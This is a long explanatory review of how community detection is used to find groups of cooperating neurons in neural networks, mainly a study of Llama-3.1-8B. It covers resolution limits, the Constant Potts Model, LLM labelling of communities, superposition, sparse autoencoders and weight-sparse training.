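Testing 14 sizes on each of 30 single layers requires 4.2 million short runs, which would take a few minutes at the GPU speed assumed earlier. Testing 100 times as many sets of layers would take several hours. The experiment's main weakness is that ranking neurons by their individual scores finds a sufficient set, but not necessarily the smallest one. If that set contained thousands of neurons, researchers would have to confirm the result with a more thorough search on some of the texts.

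Repeating the experiment with neurons at earlier words included would test for mechanisms that span several positions. If many more texts then had small, recurring groups of neurons, the restriction to the last position would be a major cause of the low coverage.

### Would coverage hold up in a larger model?

Nobody appears to have replicated the study or applied the method to a larger model. Shilov and colleagues published their code, which makes both easier. The only evidence so far on the effect of model size comes from studies of individual neurons.

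That evidence suggests that a fixed limit of 128 neurons would become more restrictive. inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the 270-million-parameter model to 21.5% in the 27-billion-parameter one, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, but by very different amounts:

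| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These totals cover the whole model, so they don't show whether any particular behaviour uses more neurons. A larger model may perform more small operations for each prediction, each with its own small community. In that case a single community would explain a smaller part of each prediction, even if it passed the tests just as often.

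Results from mixture-of-experts models are harder to compare. According to inneratom-ai, the 7.8% figure that Tigges and colleagues give leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. It could stay within the same loss limit with 12% if all its active neurons were ranked together.

Coverage could also rise in a larger model without the explanations getting better. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq, who also worked on the Llama study, warns that the same KL divergence probably reflects the loss of far more internal structure in a strong model than in a weak one, because a small fraction of a strong model's mechanisms may be enough to get most common predictions roughly right. If so, a cut-off of 0.2 would be more lenient for a larger model, and a community could pass the sufficiency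 test even though much of the processing it was supposed to explain had stopped. A comparison between model sizes would therefore have to vary the cut-offs as well as the limit on neurons, and repeat the shuffled baseline for each model.

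## How many communities should there be, and can people read them all?

As a language model is divided more finely, the groups go from a few large ones that each do many things to thousands that each do very little. Maximising modularity, the standard score for a division, sets the level of detail automatically, but on large graphs the result can be far too coarse.

### The resolution limit

Modularity rewards edges inside communities in excess of what chance predicts. Merging two communities therefore raises the score whenever the number of edges between them is greater than

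d₁ · d₂ / (2L)

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of edge ends in the two communities and L is the number of edges in the whole graph. If the graph grows while the two communities stay the same, this number eventually falls below one. A single edge between them is then more than chance predicts, so the highest-scoring division merges them.

Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, illustrate this with a ring of 30 groups of five nodes, where every node links to all others in its group and one edge joins each group to the next. The obvious division into 30 communities scores Q = 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores 0.888. Each group has 22 edge ends and the graph has 330 edges, so chance predicts 22 × 22 / 660 ≈ 0.73 edges between neighbouring groups. Merging them raises Q because the one edge that joins them is more than chance predicts.

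They show that two communities joined by a single edge, each with one edge to the rest of the graph, merge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges. Any community an algorithm finds could therefore be a merger of smaller ones if it has fewer than about √(2L) internal edges. Communities with more edges between them can merge even when they are much larger.

In a graph with a billion edges, the thresholds are about 22,400 and 44,700 edges. A community of six neurons has at most 15 internal edges, and even one of 128 neurons, the largest size Shilov and colleagues kept, has at most 8,128. Two fully linked groups of six, connected as above, would merge in any graph with more than 512 edges.

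Neurons in a graph that dense would have many more outside edges, but this would hardly help. With a billion edges among Llama-3.1-8B's 430,080 searched neurons, six average neurons would have about 27,900 edge ends in total. Two such groups would still be expected to share only 0.39 edges by chance. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) notes that suitable edge weights can improve the resolution. The threshold would still depend on the size of the whole graph, however.

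The problem also affects real data. Fortunato and Barthélemy examined a graph of 409,687 Amazon products, with about 2.5 million links between products that people bought together. Earlier researchers had used modularity to divide it into 1,684 communities, over 95% of which were small enough that each could be two or more communities merged together. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with 306 neurons, maximising modularity gave four communities, and repeating the procedure inside each one gave 15 in total. Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend this kind of check but warn that it is not a safe way to find the true communities, because it ignores the links between the original ones.

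### The Constant Potts Model

One possible fix is to multiply modularity's chance term by an adjustable number γ, so that a higher γ gives smaller communities. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, show that this moves the threshold without removing it. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, also found that when community sizes vary widely, no value of γ avoids both merging small communities, which happens when γ is low, and splitting large ones, which happens when it is high. This is a serious drawback for neurons, since the communities in Llama range from two neurons to dozens.

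The Constant Potts Model, which Shilov and colleagues used, replaces the chance term with a fixed cost. Every pair of nodes in the same community costs γ, and every edge between them earns its weight. Merging communities r and s changes the score by

e(r, s) − γ · n(r) · n(s)

where e(r, s) is the total weight of the edges between them, and n(r) and n(s) are their numbers of nodes. So a merger raises the score only if the average weight per pair of nodes, counting missing edges as zero, is greater than γ. For two groups of six with one edge of weight 1 between them, the average is 1/36 ≈ 0.028. They stay separate at any γ between 0.028 and 1, whether the rest of the graph has ten edges or a billion.

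Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov introduced this model in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (2011) and proved a more general result. If one keeps some of the communities from the best division and discards the rest of the graph, those communities are still the best division of what remains. Modularity and most other possible scores lack this property.

A method can avoid the resolution limit and still be practical to compute. In *Local resolution-limit-free Potts model for community detection*, Ronhovde and Nussinov (2008) ran a similar model on artificial graphs with over a billion edges.

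### What γ means, and who chooses it

The researcher still has to choose γ. In the Llama graph, the edge weights are z-scores, which measure how much more often two neurons matter together than chance predicts. By the usual formula, with ten million texts, two equally frequent neurons have a z-score of about 3,162 times the share of their texts that they have in common, unless they are very common. This gives γ a rough meaning:

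| γ | Average overlap needed within a community |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1% |
| 128 | 4% |
| 256 | 8% |
| 1,024 | 32% |

The factor 3,162 is the square root of ten million. With a million texts, the same overlap would produce a z-score about a third as large, and a γ of 256 would require an overlap of 26%. So the overlap that a given γ requires depends on the number of texts, even though the size of the graph doesn't affect how the model treats a given pair of communities. Anyone who repeats the study with a different number of texts would have to choose γ again.

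The choice of γ can matter more than the choice of score. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov tested several methods on artificial graphs with known communities of 20 to 100 nodes. The Constant Potts Model did extremely well when they calculated γ from the known communities, and modularity with a correctly tuned γ did about as well. The Constant Potts Model did much worse when they set γ to the graph's average density. In a real network the communities aren't known in advance, so γ can't be calculated from them, and they left open how to find a meaningful value.

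Traag, Krings and Van Dooren (2013), in *Significant Scales in Community Structure*, proposed looking for plateaus, ranges of γ over which the best division stays the same. For the two triangles joined by one edge, the plateau is wide, from 1/9 to 1, because the triangles are dense inside and barely connected to each other. But a graph can have more than one plateau. In an artificial graph of 1,000 nodes in ten groups, each made of five smaller groups, they found one plateau for the groups and another for the subgroups. Both divisions are correct, so such a graph has no single correct number of communities.

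### A tree of every division

In October 2018, Watanabe avoided choosing the number of communities by producing all the divisions at once. The method describes each hidden neuron by a list of its correlations with every input and output. For the shrunken MNIST digits, the list has 206 numbers, from 196 inputs and 10 outputs. If one neuron's list matches another's with every sign reversed, the method treats their roles as the same.

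It starts with every neuron in a group of its own and joins two groups at a time, always choosing the pair that is cheapest to join. Under Ward's method, the cost of joining groups C and C′ is

|C| · |C′| / (|C| + |C′|) · ‖m(C) − m(C′)‖²

where |C| is the number of neurons in C, m(C) is their average list, and the last factor is the squared distance between the two averages.

For example, suppose four neurons have these correlations with the outputs for "0" and "1":

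- P: 0.8 and 0.1
- Q: 0.6 and 0.1
- R: 0.1 and 0.8
- S: 0.1 and 0.4

Joining P and Q adds ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 to the within-group sum of squares, the smallest increase for any pair. Joining R and S comes next, adding 0.08. Joining the two resulting groups adds 0.61, and this jump suggests stopping at two groups. The mergers form a tree, and cutting it at different heights gives one to four groups.

Watanabe drew the MNIST tree at 4, 8 and 16 groups. Following one branch shows what a reader gains from each step:

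1. With four groups, one of them responds negatively to a region shaped like a 9 and positively to the other pixels. It is positively correlated with the outputs for 2 and 6, and negatively with those for 0, 4 and 9.
2. With eight groups, it splits into three. One is strongly related to the lower part of the picture and mainly affects 5 and 6. Another uses the 9-shaped region but mainly serves to recognise a 2. The third follows a diagonal from upper right to lower left and is negatively correlated with 4 and 9.
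3. With 16 groups, the one that recognises a 2 splits again. One part has almost the same role as before, and the other has correlations below 0.2 with every digit.

The first split is informative because it shows that different neurons account for the original group's links to 2 and 6. The second mostly separates out neurons that hardly matter. Unlike a fixed number of communities, a tree lets readers follow the more informative branches further. But because the tree is built from correlations, it doesn't establish what any group causes.

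Watanabe acknowledged that the resulting tree becomes harder to display as networks get deeper and larger. One group may contain neurons from distant layers, and the number of possible divisions grows with the number of neurons. Watanabe called for a way to select a few representative levels automatically. A tree over Llama's 430,080 searched neurons would contain 430,079 mergers, and without such a method, someone would have to interpret the group each merger produces.

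### Pooling several values of γ

Shilov and colleagues did select a few levels automatically. They divided the Llama graph at 14 values of γ, doubling from 0.25 to 2,048, and measured how many new texts the communities from each value explained. They then tried all 16,384 combinations of these values and recorded the best combination of each size:

| Values of γ | Texts explained |
|---|---|
| 256 | 5.74% |
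| 128, 512 | 8.13% |
| 128, 256, 512 | 9.03% |
| 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 9.66% |
| 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.13% |
| 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.28% |
| All 14 | 10.37% |

The best single value of γ yields explanations for only a little over half of the texts that are explained when all 14 values are used. But adding values soon stops helping, and the last eight together raise the share of texts explained by less than 0.1 percentage points. A poor choice of γ is therefore not the main reason why about 90% of texts remain unexplained.

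The selection also seems robust, since the same six values were best on both the texts used to build the graph and the new texts.

However, the measure doesn't account for how much people would have to read, since adding a level can only raise coverage, no matter how many communities it adds. Shilov and colleagues don't give the total number of communities after pooling, but at γ = 256 alone, 5,281 communities each explain at least ten texts. If the other five levels each had as many, there would be about 32,000 before removing duplicates. The six levels together have 1.8 times the coverage of the single level, but reading their communities at ten minutes each would take nearly 5,300 hours, six times the 880 hours for the single level.

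Pooling also doesn't produce a tree, because the six divisions come from separate runs and a community at one level need not split neatly into communities at the next. A reader can't start with a few broad groups and follow the interesting ones down to smaller groups, as they can in Watanabe's diagram.

### Labelling 5,281 communities

Shilov and colleagues left most of the reading to gpt-5.6-terra, a language model. For each of the 5,281 communities, they showed it up to 100 texts on which the community passed the causal tests. They included the word that actually came next and the three likeliest predictions with and without the community. The labelling model chose one of 23 labels, which the researchers had grouped into eight classes:

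| Class | Share of explained texts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The first column of figures counts only texts that at least one of these communities explains. All the communities at γ = 256 together explain 5.74% of texts, so those for retrieval and computation explain at most one text in 600. Retrieval and computation include arithmetic, copying from the context and recalling facts, which are probably what most people want explained in a language model. Most of the dictionary describes simpler behaviour, such as completing "each other" or lowering the probability of the word "fraction".

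The table suggests starting with grammar, whose roughly 150 communities cover 15.3% of the explained texts and would take a person 26 hours to read. Common phrases cover twice as many texts but have over 2,200 communities, which would take more than 370 hours. Reading communities in order of coverage would be quicker still, since the top ten account for about a quarter of everything explained at this level.

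### Can the labels be trusted?

The percentages depend partly on how the instructions rank the labels, because many communities could fit several. Suppression of a default word ranks first, so a different ranking would probably make that class smaller.

The instructions also gave expected frequencies for two labels, based on people's review of 1,378 communities: 5% for communities that promote a word regardless of context, and 1.5% for those that respond to one word with varied effects. The model was told that if either label exceeded about 10%, it was applying the tests too loosely. This may have led it to use those labels less often, and it means that agreement with the expected frequencies would be weak evidence of accuracy. Shilov and colleagues report no comparison of the model's labels with people's labels for the same communities. They treat the classes only as an illustration and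 rely on the causal tests for their quantitative claims.

There is good reason for caution. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. They asked two things of each description:

- Does the neuron activate on all the texts that refer to the concept, and only on those?
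- Does changing the neuron change how the model handles the concept?

Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

That result may not carry over to the Llama communities. The labelling model is three years newer, and its input included how the predictions changed when the researchers removed each community. Every community had also passed causal tests on the texts in question, so each one does affect those predictions.

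More recent work on single neurons is more encouraging. According to Shilov and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that can predict and simulate strong activations. But this mainly shows that the descriptions match when a neuron is active, and they could still be wrong about what the neuron does.

For communities, the bigger risk is that a label is too broad. For example, a community that promotes "each" only before "other" might get a label about reciprocal relationships. You could not detect this error from 100 examples chosen because the community works on them. You would need to test the community on texts that fit the label but were not chosen that way. The researchers ran such a test for the six-neuron "an" community.

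The same test could work for many more communities. The researchers also had a language model write a description of each community's typical text, detailed enough to produce similar texts. One could generate 100 new texts from each description and run the causal tests on them. A low pass rate would mean that the description is too broad or wrong, or that the community handles only some cases of the behaviour. For 5,281 communities this would take 528,100 texts, about a twentieth of the number used to build the graph.

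### A dictionary or a diagram?

Watanabe and colleagues promised in 2017 to extract "a global and simplified structure" from a trained network. Their diagram of the municipality network had a few communities per layer, with lines showing which fed into which. A reader could follow the whole route from inputs to predictions, even if some of it was misleading.

The Llama communities are more like a dictionary. Each is simple, and many have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers. But the collection isn't global, because it covers only part of the computation on about a tenth of texts, and 5,281 communities are too many to hold in mind. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote "22nd" can still look up the community for number endings without reading the other 5,280.

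The closest thing to an overview of the communities is a summary of which layers each class appears in. Sub-word completion is most common in the first layer, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Retrieval and computation peak around layers 17 to 22, and token suppression is concentrated in the last layers that the researchers searched. Grammar is more common from layer 18 onwards. These patterns are averages, so they are a poor guide to any particular community. For example, the "an" community, which is the most thoroughly studied, lies in layers 2 to 14 even though it belongs to the grammar class.

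Broader communities might give a simpler picture, but the researchers discarded every group of more than 128 neurons, which probably removed most of what the low values of γ produced. The small contribution of those values to coverage therefore doesn't show that large communities are useless.

The dictionary also lacks the 2017 diagram's lines between communities. It doesn't record whether one community's output affects another, so a reader can't trace a prediction through several of them. Researchers could measure this by ablating one community and checking which others change. But 5,281 communities form nearly 28 million ordered pairs. Even if only one pair in a thousand showed a noticeable effect, a diagram would need about 28,000 lines.

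## Would other units or sparser training give clearer communities?

Most community detection algorithms put each neuron in exactly one community, but many neurons respond to more than one kind of input. *DUNE* (2026), which introduces a way to split neurons into simpler subunits, gives three examples from one layer of Gemma 3 270M. One neuron responds to both code for styling web pages and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. If the model has one community for mathematics and another for everyday prose, the third neuron belongs in both.

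Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The three examples have 24, 19 and 24 subunits, but they are illustrations and don't show how common such neurons are.

One could respond by letting communities overlap, by replacing neurons with other units, or by training networks whose neurons have fewer jobs.

### Why neurons have several jobs

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether the text is computer code. Each feature has its own pattern of outputs across several neurons, and these patterns overlap.

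Two neurons, for example, can represent three features:

- A: outputs of 1 and 0
- B: outputs of −0.5 and 0.87
- C: outputs of −0.5 and −0.87

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two outputs by that feature's pattern and adding the products. If only A is present, reading A gives 1, and reading B or C gives −0.5, which the later layer can ignore by treating negative values as zero. If A and B are both present, the outputs are 0.5 and 0.87, and reading either feature gives only 0.5. So the arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. The first neuron takes part in all three features, and the second in two.

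Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, and the research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways. In the simplest, there are no more features than neurons, but the features don't line up with them. If one feature makes two neurons output 1 and 1, and another makes them output 1 and −1, both neurons respond to both features. Adding and subtracting the outputs separates the features perfectly, without a larger set of units. In another, the model represents features non-linearly. In the third, it composes representations without having separate features, so there may be no fixed list of units to sort into communities.

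### Letting communities overlap

Suppose two mechanisms of six neurons share one neuron, X, for 11 neurons in total. Every pair of neurons in the same mechanism has an edge of weight 1. Under the Constant Potts Model, any γ between 1/6 and 1 puts X with one mechanism and leaves the other with five neurons. Below 1/6, all 11 neurons merge into one community, and no value of γ recovers both mechanisms.

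Shilov and colleagues list this restriction among the limitations of their work on Llama-3.1-8B. They pooled communities from six values of γ, so a neuron can be in different groups at different levels. But pooling would not help in the example above, because no level contains the whole second mechanism.

How much this matters depends on the neuron. The six-neuron community for "an" works about as well when any one neuron is removed. But the community that copies names relies on a single neuron in layer 23, and if the algorithm had assigned that neuron elsewhere, a description of the other six would have left out the most important neuron.

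The 2017 method of Watanabe and colleagues treats each neuron as belonging to one community and estimates the probability that it belongs to each. A probability of 0.77 therefore expresses uncertainty about which community the neuron belongs to, not partial membership. Their later decomposition into tasks does let a neuron take part in several.

Another approach is to assign each edge, rather than each neuron, to one community. A neuron then belongs to every community that contains one of its edges, so X would be in both mechanisms. But this requires far more computation. If each Llama neuron has 1,000 edges, as assumed earlier, there are 215 million edges to sort and about 2 × 10¹¹ pairs of edges that share a neuron. One iteration of Leiden would take nearly three days instead of about four minutes, if the graph fitted in memory.

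A remedy that takes less compute is to keep the ordinary division and then add each neuron to any other community where its average edge weight to the members exceeds γ. This puts X in both mechanisms and takes a single pass over the edges.

Allowing communities to overlap also makes it easier to find groups that exist only by chance. With ten communities, a neuron can be assigned in ten ways if it must belong to exactly one, but in 1,023 ways if it can belong to one or more. A fair test would therefore have to run the same overlapping method on shuffled data. Overlap would also give people more and larger communities to read.

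Splitting neurons into subunits before building the graph would have a similar effect, since each subunit could go into a different community. With about 22 subunits per neuron, the Llama graph would have 9.5 million nodes. Leiden has handled graphs of that size, but someone would first have to learn the subunits for 430,080 neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces the neurons with new units that it learns from a model's activity. It takes a list of numbers x from somewhere inside the model, often the residual stream, and converts it into a longer list f that is mostly zeros. Then it tries to rebuild x from f. Training minimises

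‖x − Dec(f)‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f)

where Dec(f) is the rebuilt list. The entries of f are the new units, which researchers also call features. In the example with two neurons, an SAE with three features could recover A, B and C exactly.

SAEs can separate some of the features that individual neurons mix together. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of an image classifier. The SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into features with a more consistent meaning and revealed curve detectors that nobody had found by looking at single neurons.

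One can then look for communities of features. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, did this for 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, of which about 41 are active at a time. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in the same block. As the strength of the link between two features, they used the phi coefficient:

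φ = (m₁₁ · m₀₀ − m₁₀ · m₀₁) / √(m₁ · m₀ · m′₁ · m′₀)

Here m₁₁ counts the blocks where both features are active, m₀₀ those where neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ those where only one is. Under the root, m₁ and m₀ count the blocks with and without the first feature, and m′₁ and m′₀ count those with and without the second. If each feature is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks and both are active in 40, φ = (40 × 840 − 60 × 60) / 90,000 ≈ 0.33. If the features were independent, they would both be active in 10 blocks and φ would be 0.

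Spectral clustering divided the features into two groups, one most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When set to produce three groups, it mainly split the English group into features for short messages and dialogue and features for long scientific papers.

Li and colleagues then found that features in the same group tended to point in similar directions. A feature's direction is the list of numbers it adds to the rebuilt activations. The match was 954 standard deviations better than chance when they compared the groups with clusters of similar directions, and 74 when they trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction.

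Those numbers rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how close the match is. As with the n-cuts of ImageNet classifiers, the number of standard deviations is large partly because the randomised versions barely vary. The researchers also tried five measures of co-occurrence and reported the significance for the one that matched the geometry best, although that choice couldn't produce an effect this large. Neither test used an untrained model as a control, which would have shown how much of the match comes from training.

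The bigger limitation is that a group of more than 5,000 features explains little about what the model does. Li and colleagues ran no ablations, and their groups correspond to kinds of document, much like the communities of neurons that Yu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5. The 270 groups of features that Sun and colleagues later found in the same Gemma model are much finer, and suppressing them affected the capabilities linked to them.

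SAEs also create a new grouping problem. Some things a model represents are continuous, such as position in the week, which one can picture as a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAEs cover such shapes with many narrow, partly redundant features instead of capturing each shape as a whole. It recommends tools that treat groups of features as units.

Community detection is an obvious candidate for this, but a circle is an awkward case. Each feature would connect mostly to its neighbours on either side, so the graph would be a ring with no natural place to cut. Depending on γ, an algorithm could return the whole ring or several arbitrary arcs. Relatedly, Li and colleagues say that nobody knows whether single features, groups, or groups of groups are the best units to study.

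### The case for neurons

If neurons were thoroughly mixed, explaining even a simple behaviour would take a huge number of them. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the neurons by an attribution score on 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence patterns, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and set the others to their average outputs. They did the same with SAE features.

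They scored each set of units by its faithfulness:

(margin with only the set intact − margin with everything ablated) / (margin of the full model − margin with everything ablated)

The margin is how much the model favours the right verb over the wrong one. If the margin is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the set intact, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated the set and computed the same ratio, which should be close to 0.

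About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, and the SAE features needed about as many units. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the output of the whole feed-forward layer in place of the neurons themselves. That output is a list of 4,096 numbers, each of which mixes the contributions of all 14,336 neurons. Using the neurons themselves required about a hundredth as many units. The earlier study that grouped GPT-2's units by independent component analysis also used these mixed outputs, which may be one reason its groups were so unspecific.

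The rest of the gap came from the attribution score. With integrated gradients, a standard method that averages ten gradients, neurons still looked somewhat worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with RelP, which replaces each non-linear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the given text, then computes only one gradient. Shilov and colleagues did not include RelP among the eight scores they compared, so it might improve their graph too.

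Neurons have other practical advantages over SAE features. They are already part of the model, whereas researchers have to train new SAEs to follow a model through training. An SAE also never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so any explanation based on its features includes an error term that nobody can interpret, and it can split one concept into several features.

This evidence is strong for simple grammar, and further results from two Gemma 2 models are consistent with it. Arora and colleagues also identified small sets of neurons that represent an intermediate step, such as the state a city is in when the model has to name that state's capital, and found that changing those neurons changes the answer.

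But the results don't show that each neuron has only one function. A circuit of 200 neurons can be enough for subject–verb agreement even if all 200 also do something else on other texts. Superposition predicts this, provided the functions are rarely needed together. So a graph built from one behaviour could have clear communities while a graph built from ten million varied texts joins unrelated behaviours through shared neurons.

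### Do neurons only seem mixed?

Researchers at Goodfire have gone further and questioned whether neurons are as mixed as they look. According to Shilov and colleagues, Nick Cammarata argues that much apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization across related patterns". Roughly, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may be responding to patterns the model has learned to treat as related. If so, describing a shared neuron better might be more useful than assigning it to a second community.

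The measurements by Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, only partly fit this view. The mixture-of-experts model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, still works without most of its expert neurons' activations. This shows that only a small share of those neurons matters at a time, but not that each has a single meaning.

However, the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 attempt to explain the neurons of GPT-2 automatically. The explanations correlated well with behaviour (0.8 or more) for over 1,000 neurons, but not for the vast majority. The largest GPT-2 has 307,200 feed-forward neurons, so 1,000 is about 0.3%. Better labelling models would probably raise that share, but it is unclear by how much.

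*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives mixed evidence for using neurons as the units. Its subtitle supports neurons by claiming that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". But the paper also reports a preliminary look at two other Qwen mixture-of-experts models, one that routes each token to ten of 512 experts and one that routes each token to eight of 256. Neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token, were important and mostly polysemantic. Among the other experts, the top two carried more than half of the influence in a layer. In many layers one expert dominated, and its neurons responded to similar themes.

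This suggests that such a model may represent a feature with a few neurons from one expert. If so, the architecture would already supply rough boundaries for communities within a layer, and an algorithm would only have to link them across layers. This hypothesis is worth testing, but it is based on only a handful of examples that people inspected by hand.

### Rewarding separate groups during training

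Researchers who are free to train a new network can push it towards clearer communities. Filan and colleagues did so by penalising the eigenvalues λ that spectral clustering uses. A small λ means that the graph divides with little weight crossing between the parts. The effect of one edge weight on λ is

∂λ/∂wᵢⱼ = [(fᵢ − fⱼ)² − λ(fᵢ² + fⱼ²)] / Σ dₖfₖ²

where fᵢ is the number that the eigenvector gives to node i and dₖ is the degree of node k. For the two triangles joined by one edge, this is 0.12 for the bridge and −0.04 for the edge between two outer corners. Training that lowers λ therefore weakens the bridge and strengthens the triangles.

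They penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Each row of the table averages ten networks.

| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
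| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut, but the shuffled copies had even lower n-cuts, so the improvement came from the sizes of the weights and not from how training arranged them. With pruning, the penalty produced better-than-chance communities in most networks. The pruned networks made over 50% more errors with the penalty than without it, although Filan and colleagues say that little accuracy is lost. Even with both pruning and the penalty, 46% of the weight left the average community.

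Most of the computation that kept this network small came from a coding problem, so the penalty should be practical to compute for much larger image classifiers, though it may not work on them. Computing all the eigenvalues for VGG-16's 4,224 channels at each of 400,000 training steps would take on the order of 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, at most a few per cent of the total for training.

Their other method needs no eigenvalues. Before training, they gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. This keeps the average size of the weights the same but raises the share of total weight between neurons with the same tag from 10% to 46%.

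Fully connected networks that started this way had clearer communities after ordinary training, especially with pruning, and were just as accurate. Convolutional networks hardly benefited. The architecture may not be the reason, because the factors used for them were gentler (0.8 and 2.8) and put only 28% of the weight within tags.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark used a different penalty in *Seeing is Believing*. They gave every neuron a position in space and penalized the network for the length of each connection. On many simple tasks, this produced modules visible in a drawing of the network. Whether the method scales to large language models is an open question, according to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics.

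*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) used a loss that directly rewards a network for dividing into clusters. The paper tested it on convolutional networks, small transformers and language models, so penalties of this kind have at least been tried on more than digit classifiers.

### Training with very few connections

The most thorough attempt at a readable language model enforces sparse weights instead of encouraging separate groups. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

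Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to test sparsely trained models, such as choosing whether a piece of quoted text in code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it with every other part fixed at its average value. The sets in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

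Readers can follow the smallest circuits completely. The circuit for quotation marks, for example, has 12 nodes and nine connections in total. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end.

In a circuit for closing brackets, an attention head measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging the number of opening brackets over the text so far. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100 tokens. The model should therefore make mistakes on long lists, and the researchers found that it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests they use a related mechanism.

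Weight-sparse models would suit the 2017 method of Watanabe and colleagues much better than Llama does. Most of their weights are exactly zero, so there is no need to choose a cut-off ξ for ignoring small ones. The remaining connections also seem more meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

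But a readable circuit may not be a well-separated community. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine, and the other 32 serve other purposes. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They started from known tasks to find their circuits and did not test whether a community detection algorithm would find them.

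Some neurons also remain polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models are too narrow to give every concept its own unit.

### The cost, and models that already exist

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Training Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, or 500,000 GPU hours at the speed assumed earlier. If the same ratio held at that size, training an equally capable weight-sparse model would take 50 to 500 million GPU hours. Finding and testing communities in the existing model takes perhaps a few thousand GPU hours.

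Gao and colleagues also could not scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. With the number of non-zero weights fixed, wider models were both more capable and more interpretable, so this limit may rise. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, but hope for a series of interpretable ones up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

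None of these training methods can explain a dense model that already exists, because retraining produces a different network whose communities may differ from the original's. If a company retrained its deployed chatbot to find out why it gave some answer, it would learn only how another model might have produced that answer.

Gao and colleagues tried to get around this with bridges, which translate between the activity of an existing dense model and that of a sparse model. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together until a computation could switch from one model to the other partway through and still produce the dense model's predictions.

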